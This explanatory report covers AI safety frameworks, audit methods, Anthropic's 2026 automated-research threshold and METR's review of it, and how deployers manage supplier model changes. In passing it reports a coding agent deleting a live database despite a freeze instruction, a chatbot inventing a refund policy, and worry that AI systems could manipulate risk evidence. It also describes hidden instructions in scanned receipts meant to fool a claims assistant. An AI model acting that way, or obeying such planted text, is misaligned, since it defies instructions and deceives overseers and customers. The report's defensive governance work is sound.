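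None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January. Two related laws have already passed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. To prepare, a developer can practice shutting a model down and start keeping test records that an outsider could check.

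### How developers' frameworks scored

Laws that rely on developers' own frameworks work only as well as those frameworks are written. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how developers identify, analyze and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0 percent, for not mentioning the subject, to 100 percent, for exemplary treatment.

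Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. Cohere had the lowest, 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a developer copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance, where the best practices together would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Many developers could therefore improve by adopting practices that others already use.

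The frameworks did especially badly on updating for new risks. Nine of the 12 scored zero on finding risks outside the categories they already track, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. OpenAI's earlier framework included a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk, but its later one did not. Ten developers scored 10 percent or less on feeding newly discovered risks back into the assessment process. Meta did best, with 75 percent, because it allowed for new areas of risk and committed to designing tests for newly identified threats. But its process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so it could miss a model that makes the hardest step much easier.

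These scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company that ignores a detailed document would still score well, and good practices wouldn't raise the score of a short one. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of a model's properties and test results), although it had committed to share evaluation results. The grades also involve judgment. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI, the organization behind the study, had helped the Abu Dhabi company G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so the scores don't reflect the 2026 rewrite.

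The zeros for new risks are harder to dismiss, because a commitment to look for unfamiliar risks is easy to write down. A company can start by keeping a list of incidents and near misses that fit none of its existing ratings. If the list has three similar entries by the yearly policy review, someone should propose a new category or explain why none is needed.

### What an auditor should check

An auditor can easily confirm that reviews took place and that someone signed the minutes. It is more useful to find out whether the system would have worked when it was needed. Five checks are practical for most companies:

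1. **How long did responses really take?** For each trigger that has gone off, the auditor finds four dates: when the capability changed, when staff detected it, when they decided, and when the new safeguards worked. If the longest total exceeds the response time that staff assumed when they set the trigger, the safety margin is too small.
2. **Would the triggers have worked for past models?** The auditor takes earlier models in order, uses only the results available at each date, and records when the trigger would have gone off. Models released after staff chose the trigger are the fairest test, because staff couldn't have fitted the value to them.
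3. **What happened in drills?** The auditor can arrange for a false test result to arrive at two in the morning, and time how long it takes someone to revoke the agent's passwords. NVIDIA's framework commits the company to regular safety drills, for which Stelling and colleagues gave it the best score on escalation procedures.
4. **Which actions are overdue?** The auditor lists everything that past reviews ordered, with due dates and completion dates, and looks for permissions that are still active after their expiry dates. The age of the oldest unfinished action may be more revealing than the average.
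5. **Which reviews changed something?** The auditor counts how many reviews altered a rating, a trigger value or a safeguard, and in which direction.

Of these, replaying past models comes closest to testing the triggers themselves, but few companies have enough cases for a firm conclusion. Even if a trigger would have given enough warning in all five of five past cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A single failure is easier to interpret, because the auditor can find out why the warning came late.

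An auditor should also check how many reviews led to changes. If one review in five ought to change something, the chance that 12 in a row would rightly change nothing is 0.8¹², or about 7 percent, so the auditor should be suspicious of such a record. But if staff know that the auditor counts changes, they can make trivial ones. The auditor should pick several reviews that changed nothing and ask what evidence would have led to a different decision. If nobody can answer, the meeting probably wasn't a real review.

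The auditor, not the company, should choose which records to examine. Seven of the 12 frameworks in the 2025 study scored zero on internal audit. G42 commits to yearly external audits of its compliance. Anthropic commits to roughly yearly third-party reviews, but these cover only whether it followed its main procedures. Judging whether a rating is correct takes technical expertise and access to the evidence behind it. METR has had some of that access in its external reviews of Anthropic.

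## A trigger in practice: Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that it was still below its own threshold for automated AI research. It then let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks, and on 10 November it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. This trigger is unusually hard to operate because it depends on a rate of progress, which takes longer to measure than a single model's capabilities.

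### What counts as meeting the threshold

Anthropic has the threshold mainly because a developer that speeds up its research with its own AI could reach every other dangerous capability sooner than planned. Anthropic is also concerned about automated research in energy, robotics and weapons, but for now it evaluates only AI research, which it finds easier to assess.

Under the version of the policy in force since 8 July, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than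 extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

In the policy's example (see step five), effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, because computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple. A developer that achieves two years' growth in one, or 81-fold, has doubled its rate of progress:

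acceleration = ln(this year's growth) ÷ ln(normal year's growth)

A year of 18-fold growth may sound like a doubling, but it is an acceleration of only 1.3.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company updated this threshold between its February and August reports. "Doubling" could refer to how much researchers get done or to how fast AI improves, and a footnote in the July version specifies the second.

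The two are far apart. If computing power still triples each year, 81-fold growth requires algorithmic efficiency to rise 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so making them three times as productive wouldn't be enough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally. Algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of the speedup in labor. Combining her model with the policy's example gives:

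acceleration = (1 + √labor speedup) ÷ 2

When researchers work twice as fast, progress becomes only about 1.2 times as fast, and doubling the rate of progress takes a ninefold speedup in their work. Cotra's own estimate is about tenfold, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but she considers that figure very uncertain.

### The evidence up to August

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. It relied partly on a survey of its own staff. In a review published in May, METR found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument did not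 account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons that weren't in the report. By then METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. Any such reports would lag behind the automation itself. METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people with better questions and publish evidence that would give earlier warning.

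Surveys of this kind are hard to interpret even when enough people answer. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines the fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview. Taken literally, the estimate means that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. The paper considers a speedup that large very unlikely. By the formula above, a fourfold speedup would have meant an acceleration of 1.5.

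Anthropic published other measurements in June. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent. In another internal test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. These tests probably give earlier warning than a survey, but neither result can be converted directly into a rate of research progress.

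On 14 August, Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its risk rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence because models had reached the ceiling of its best task-based tests. It raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that one of its classifiers guarding against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

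In its public report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, which put the acceleration below the threshold (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version, which METR later read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version pointed to 1.97.

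In the policy's example, an acceleration of 1.97 means 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold for an acceleration of two. No available measurement could reliably distinguish them. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

### What METR measured

METR worked on the larger assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze the data. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

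The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, so it could include models the company never released. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. He adds that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in a system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to about 1.9.

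The estimate depends heavily on how METR does the analysis. The last column converts each result into the terms of the policy's example. This conversion is only illustrative, because AECI doesn't measure effective compute.

| Result | Acceleration | Yearly growth, if the normal rate is ninefold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81-fold |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| 95% interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 | 27- to 470-fold |
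| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11- to 585-fold |
| Analysis including all developers' models | 1.4 | 22-fold |

The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models and from assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Brinsa reports that METR found most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so METR couldn't dismiss the low estimates as bad fits.

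METR gave two possible explanations for why the result was lower when it included all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores may be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

Most of the team settled on the overall estimate given in step two, about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

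The threshold also requires a plausible link to automation. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 percent. That figure is a judgment, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on how much AI had contributed. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

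In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The formula above converts a 12-fold speedup into an acceleration of 2.2, which is close to METR's overall estimate. Cotra also noticed that such reports matched her calculation well. But the agreement depends on a very simple model, and the staff estimates have the same weaknesses as the survey that METR criticized in May.

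### What Anthropic kept private

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. The evidence it removed included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions affected them. METR cautions that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

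Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but considered the details commercially sensitive. There is also a safety argument for the redactions, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its rate of progress could help competitors do the same.

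That argument is weaker for the August estimate. A rival could learn very little about how to train a model from the number 1.97, and it became public in November anyway. Anthropic could have published its central estimate and range in August without revealing the methods behind them.

The terms of outside review improved during the year. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review entirely, although it made no redactions. They had seen only the company's internal report, whereas for the automation review METR also had interviews and extensive internal data.

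METR still depended on Anthropic in several ways. Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data, and partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticized redactions. A reviewer with a legal right to the evidence would not have that worry. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should want to see the full report, and endorses a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

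### From "imminently" to "met"

The announcements came within about a week:

- **2 November.** After an amended prospectus stated that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, the company said that its current models had not crossed it, according to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*.
- **5 November.** METR published its assessment. In a separate paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But it thought the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by then.
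- **9 November.** In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but that this was uncertain.
- **10 November.** In a second amendment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains how the last two statements can both be true. The system card concerns a single model, whereas Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The policy allows this because it covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects.

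Cotra had concluded four days earlier that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment, saw only the public version, and was writing in a personal capacity. She is especially worried about compounding, in which faster research produces better models, which then speed up research further. A simple extrapolation of that process reaches superintelligence within a year. METR itself reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, but that Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting this could come soon.

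### Was it in time?

If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date of the models METR reviewed, it took 118 days to declare it. The company had privately estimated an almost twofold speedup by 14 August, so detection would have taken about 30 days and the decision another 88. At twice the normal pace, 118 days is enough time for about eight months of ordinary progress.

METR calls the crossing plausible, not certain, and Anthropic had thought in August that its estimate was more likely too high. So the delay may have been shorter, or there may have been none. But the company also thought it plausible that it was already above two. If it had put the chance of that at 30 percent, then under the rule for false alarms in step two, declaring the threshold met would have been the better choice unless a false alarm was more than 43 percent as harmful as a miss. A false alarm would probably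 have been far less harmful than that, because Anthropic already planned to adopt most of the safeguards linked to the threshold, and its rating of the risk could have stayed at "low".

A reasonable argument for waiting is that people may stop paying attention if a company declares its most serious thresholds met whenever it can't exclude the possibility. The "we can't rule it out" level from step one would have avoided this problem. Anthropic could have used it in August and started the corresponding work without claiming to be sure the threshold had been met.

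Measuring a rate takes time. Suppose progress doubles overnight on 1 January. At the end of June, comparing the past twelve months with the old rate would give an acceleration of (6 × 1 + 6 × 2) ÷ 12, or 1.5. The result would reach 2 only at the end of December. METR reduced this problem by comparing the periods before and after October 2025, but that left it with fewer recent models, which is partly why its intervals are wide. Anthropic's definition has the strength of letting the company act on what it expects. Otherwise, it might still have been waiting in November.

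The baseline is a weaker part of the definition. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained period before AI contributed significantly, so someone has to decide when that period ended. METR noted that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. If the correct baseline were 20 percent faster than the one METR used, METR's estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Anthropic could settle this in advance by publishing the baseline dates and the index it uses, and recalculating the estimate the same way for each new model.

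Anthropic also had no lower trigger before this threshold. METR describes the threshold as an early warning, since a doubled pace isn't itself a catastrophe, but Anthropic tied its plans for the most dangerous stage of AI development to it. Its policy mentions an earlier, milder threshold as a possibility, and a 1.5-fold speedup would have been an obvious choice. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated the speedup at 1.5 or more in its system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. If staff surveys had counted, the fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview would have set off this lower trigger in April. That might have been a false alarm, so the first response should have been a small step, such as bringing in METR then, four months earlier than Anthropic did.

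### What the threshold sets in motion

The same table in Anthropic's policy lists what the company will do about automated research. Anthropic plans unconventional research projects to protect its systems from the best-resourced attackers. It will collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by people or models. It also plans systematic alignment assessments and internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than its paid outside testers do. It will publish risk reports on this work and have at least one outside expert review them.

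External review, largely optional before, therefore becomes an expectation at this level of capability. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that in August, Anthropic's trust had the power to request an outside review of the company's whole report but had not used it.

These are substantial plans, and the logs in particular would help with the unmonitored activity described in step three. But the policy's table gives no dates for them, and none directly slows the accelerating research. If crossing the threshold is a sign that less time is left, the response should include either finishing the safeguards sooner or gaining more time to finish them.

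Anthropic recommends much more for the industry at this threshold. It says a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that well-resourced states couldn't steal them. The developer should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence in its risk assessment. This concern already applies in practice, because the August report includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. However, since the February rewrite, Anthropic has not promised to follow these recommendations unilaterally.

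The company has been consistent about this. In June it said it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, because otherwise a halt would merely change who was ahead. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve AI more slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds the same position in the October prospectus. By his reading, Anthropic will host outside evaluators on its own, but considers the rest of its proposal for slowing down useful only if the industry joins in. He also points out that the company's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

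An investor could therefore see the 10 November determination as good news, while a safety officer should see it as a warning. This conflict makes it more important for the company to write down beforehand what it will do when it reaches the threshold, though it doesn't mean the determination is wrong.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a release delay. The timing alone doesn't show that the determination caused it, since companies also delay releases because of failed tests, security flaws or a shortage of computing power. The delay would count as a response to the trigger only if the company's records linked it to the determination and included the conditions for release.

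## How organizations that deploy other companies' models can do this

A company that only buys access to Anthropic's models can't interview Anthropic's staff or study its internal data, as METR could, and a supplier may change a model without telling its customers. But the deployer controls what the model can access and which of its actions need approval, and for many uses these affect the risk more than the model's ability does.

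Deployers also see only their own use of a model. Suppose an insurer uses another company's model to help with 2,000 small home claims a month, and a certain kind of forged receipt fools the model once in every 100,000 claims. The insurer would wait about four years, on average, for its first case. A thousand customers of that size would have about 20 cases a month between them, so the supplier could learn of the problem within days if customers reported them.

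### Changes that should reopen a rating

| Change | How the deployer finds out | First step |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier's notice, a new version number, or different results on a fixed set of tests | Test the new version before switching, if the supplier allows it |
| New tools or permissions | A request from staff, or an automated check of the system's accounts | Rate the new use before granting access |
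| More autonomy | A manager proposes dropping a human approval | Measure the error rate while people still approve everything |
| New users or data | Access lists and usage logs | Check whether the old evidence covers them |
| Different supplier safeguards | The supplier's notice, or the model accepts test requests it used to refuse | Restrict access until someone has retested |
| An incident elsewhere | News, security advisories, the supplier's reports | Test whether the same failure could happen here |

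Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, notes that suppliers often update models without announcing it, and cites a study that measured changes in the behavior of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. Iyer recommends that companies look for changes themselves instead of relying on a record of announced ones.

Incidents at other organizations can be just as informative. Iyer lists several. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to freeze all changes. Any company whose own agent could write to a database then had a reason to check whether it was relying on a similar instruction to prevent the same thing. In another case, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was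 a separate legal entity.

### Preparing for a supplier's changes

An inventory lists every use of AI, with its supplier, model version, permissions and owner. It should also list the systems that act on the AI's output, where Iyer expects some of the worst failures. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, a simpler case of the same problem, officials estimated people's income by averaging it, and an automated debt-recovery system treated the estimates as actual income, raising about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. An insurer's payment system could similarly treat an AI's approval as an adjuster's decision.

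Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model until the supplier retires it, which gives the insurer time to test the next one. The supplier may still change the filters around the model, so the insurer should keep testing the version it uses. Staying on an old version can also mean missing improvements. For example, GPT-6 Astra refused far more disallowed cyber requests than GPT-5.6 Sol.

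A *regression test set* is a fixed collection of tasks that staff rerun after each change to find out whether something has stopped working. The insurer could store 500 past claims with the correct decision for each, and run them through both the old and new versions. This takes much less data than comparing two separate samples, because only the claims on which the versions disagree can reveal which is better. Suppose they disagree on 12 claims, and the old version is right about 10 of them. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of the new version being right about two or fewer would be:

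(1 + 12 + 66) ÷ 2¹² ≈ 2%

The insurer therefore has good reason to reject the new version, and it needs to study only 12 claims to find out what went wrong. Staff should add a claim to the set whenever the assistant makes a new kind of mistake. Otherwise, the set will gradually stop resembling the assistant's actual work.

In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the corporate lawyer Anjella Shirkhanloo argues that contracts should require suppliers to disclose model updates. The notice a deployer should ask for depends on how long it needs to respond. If the insurer needs 12 days to collect test results, 10 to examine the errors, 20 to adjust its instructions to the model and 7 to decide, it needs 49 days in total. Thirty days' notice would be too short, while 60 would leave 11 days to spare. The contract can also require notice of changes to safeguards and of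 serious incidents at other customers. A small customer may be unable to negotiate these terms, but it can compare suppliers' standard terms and plan for unannounced changes.

The insurer also needs a fallback. If an adjuster takes ten minutes per claim, 2,000 claims a month take 333 hours, which is work for two or three people. If the insurer has let those people go, managers will hesitate to switch the assistant off because claims will pile up. A second supplier's model could take over if the insurer has already tested it, though the two models may make some of the same mistakes.

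Someone must also be able to stop the system. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes new guidance for US bank examiners, under which human monitoring requires both "authority and practical ability to intervene". At the insurer, any claims manager on duty could have the authority. They would also need a control that works at night without the supplier's help, such as a way to disable the assistant's account in the payment system.

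### Different controls for different systems

*Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) argues that controls should depend on whether a system keeps learning while in use and on how far its decisions spread.

| | Effects stay within one task | Effects spread to other functions or companies |
|---|---|---|
| Static system | Rules and tests before launch, then monitoring | The same, plus a map of connected systems and checks for failures that spread |
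| System that keeps learning | Rules, tests and monitoring, plus regular audits of its actual decisions | All of these |

They classify many generative AI models as static because the models don't update during use. That is accurate for a fixed version, but if the supplier replaces the model every few months, its behavior changes without the deployer doing anything. The deployer should therefore audit actual decisions too.

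Their most practical findings come from banks. For each approved use, one bank recorded a risk tier, the controls that tier required, and who could approve changes. It then built these requirements into its lending software, so staff couldn't skip a validation step. Exceptions needed approval from both the business side and the risk side. In another case, risk teams ran 100 existing client files through a new lending model and compared its recommendations with those of the managers who knew the clients. Investigating the disagreements is a good way to find faulty reasoning, but 100 files are too few to measure a low error rate. Even if the model made no errors on them, its true error rate could still be about 3 percent.

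A third bank had trouble with its fraud detection, although the model's predictions were mostly sound. Alerts went to the wrong team, or stayed unresolved because nobody was responsible for the next step. Testing the model alone would not have revealed these problems. The bank went through the process step by step and reassigned responsibilities.

Lanzolla and colleagues interviewed people at seven organizations between 2022 and 2025 and used public documents from more than 40 other financial institutions. They did not compare losses at organizations that match controls to the type of system with losses at those that don't, so nobody knows how much harm the approach prevents.

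### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews significant changes to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the new version. This review is slow for software that improves every few months. In December 2022, Congress let the agency approve changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan go through the usual process.

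A deployer can do something similar internally. The insurer might agree that a new version of the same model can go live if it passes a test on the 500 stored claims, while a new permission always requires a new rating. Device makers choose their own changes, but the insurer can't predict what its supplier will change, so its plan has to specify which tests any new version must pass and what happens if it fails.

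### Bank guidance and generative AI

On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies that supervise US banks replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models, including purchased ones. The new version, published by the Federal Reserve as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, but still recommends that banks validate purchased models and monitor their results. It also recommends more analysis before a bank uses a model for a new purpose. If a bank urgently needs a model that it hasn't yet validated, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. The people who challenge a model should have enough expertise, independence and influence to get it changed.

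But the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", although ratings for these models probably go out of date fastest. The agencies still expect banks to govern them through their wider risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

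On 4 November, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, which it intends to update regularly. The OCC uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what most people call AI. Under the framework, banks would base risk ratings on the possible consequences, how much authority the system has, and how closely people oversee it. The OCC notes that a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Morrison Foerster adds that a bank may reassess each use before deployment and after any material change, and monitor rare, harmful events as well as average performance.

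State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

Neither the April guidance nor the OCC's framework sets enforceable requirements. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the April guidance, though they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices. Other deployers can use both documents as free checklists.

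### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of these practices legal duties for deployers of "high-risk" systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires them to monitor the system and, if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, to suspend its use and promptly inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*.

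These duties don't apply yet. The EU delayed them when it amended the Act in 2026, partly because European standards bodies had missed their deadlines. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An insurer that uses an outside supplier's model will generally answer to national authorities, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

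A change can also shift legal responsibility to the deployer. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that deployers take on a provider's duties if they substantially modify a system or repurpose it for a high-risk use. Under the Act, a *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. As with the FDA's plans, changes the provider assessed in advance don't count.

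A home-claims assistant probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. If the insurer reused the assistant to price health insurance, it could have to complete the documentation and assessments required of a provider. A new use should therefore prompt a legal check as well as a new rating.

### Proposals for agents and public bodies

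Several papers from 2026 propose fuller systems, but none of those discussed here tested its proposal in a working organization.

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose an automated inventory of banks' AI agents. They score each agent's possible impact from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). Software regularly checks the supplier's version number, and an agent can lose its approval to run if the number changes. If an agent fails its tests, the system also blocks every agent that depends on it.

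In a simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six dependent agents and left the other ten running. This follows from the blocking rule, so the simulation shows that the software works as designed, but not that it would reduce a bank's losses. A more useful result for deployers is that a common way of calibrating the alarm for unusual behavior flagged roughly 90 percent of the highest-tier agents that were behaving normally. Anyone who buys such an alarm should first test it on normal behavior.

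Iyer concludes that the most serious uncovered failures occur where one team's software treats another team's AI output as certain. Iyer reached this conclusion by scoring invented scenarios and does not claim that real teams behave as modeled. The public incidents make the argument plausible but can't show how common such failures are.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that public bodies rate each use of AI by its type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and how easily someone can reverse an error. Specified events would automatically trigger stricter controls. Officials would also review the arrangements every three or six months, including any model updates and the public body's dependence on suppliers. Xavier argues that a public body can't pass its responsibility on to a supplier, and acknowledges that the framework hasn't been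 tested empirically.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts ranked possible projects. They ranked rules for what agents may access and do third for importance. A risk-management framework for agents ranked tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness. These rankings are opinions, and some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from the recommendations. Still, permissions are a sensible place to start because a deployer can change them without the supplier's help.

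### From drafting letters to approving payments

In a hypothetical example, an insurer starts using an AI assistant in March to draft letters that explain adjusters' decisions. From June, the insurer wants it to approve small home claims as well. The assistant would be allowed to approve a claim or pass it to an adjuster, but not to refuse one.

| Entry | 2 March: drafts letters | 1 June: also approves payments |
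|---|---|---|
| Permission | Read claim files | Pay up to $1,000 per claim, about 2,000 times a month |
| Level before safeguards | Low | High |
| Level after safeguards | Low | Medium |
| Safeguards | An adjuster reads every letter | A daily limit of $50,000; one automatic payment per customer a year; monthly checks by adjusters |
| Evidence | Adjusters found factual errors in 4 of 100 letters | The assistant wrongly approved 2 of 775 test claims |
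| Triggers | A new version or permission | The same, plus 3 wrong payments in a monthly sample of 200, or reaching the daily limit |
| Response | Stop using the drafts until someone has reviewed the change | Return payments to adjusters the same day; decide within 7 days |
| Owner | Customer service manager | Head of claims |
| Review | Expires 1 September | First review 30 June; expires 31 August, then every three months |

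The insurer first has to decide what percentage of automatic approvals can be wrong. Each automatic approval saves ten minutes of an adjuster's time, worth $7.50 at $45 an hour. If the average payment is $500 and the insurer can't recover wrong ones, it breaks even at an error rate of 7.50 ÷ 500, or 1.5 percent. It sets the limit at 1 percent to allow for other costs.

Approving 300 claims without an error would be enough to support that limit under the rule in step three. But an assistant with a true error rate of 0.3 percent, well within the limit, would have only a 41 percent chance of passing. A larger test can allow a few errors and still be strict. If the insurer tests 775 approvals and accepts up to three errors, an assistant with a 1 percent error rate has about a 5 percent chance of passing, while one with a 0.3 percent rate has a 79 percent chance. The insurer runs this test in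 May on live claims, which adjusters decide without seeing the assistant's answer. At 2,000 claims a month, the test takes about 12 days.

An average error rate is a poor measure of the risk from deliberate attacks, such as instructions that a claimant hides in a scanned receipt. If the insurer plants 50 such receipts and none works, the true success rate could still be 6 percent. A fraudster who tried 20 times would then have a 71 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The insurer therefore sends a customer's second claim within a year to an adjuster. The total on a normal day is about $33,000, and the daily limit of $50,000 also caps the loss if many fraudsters find the same trick.

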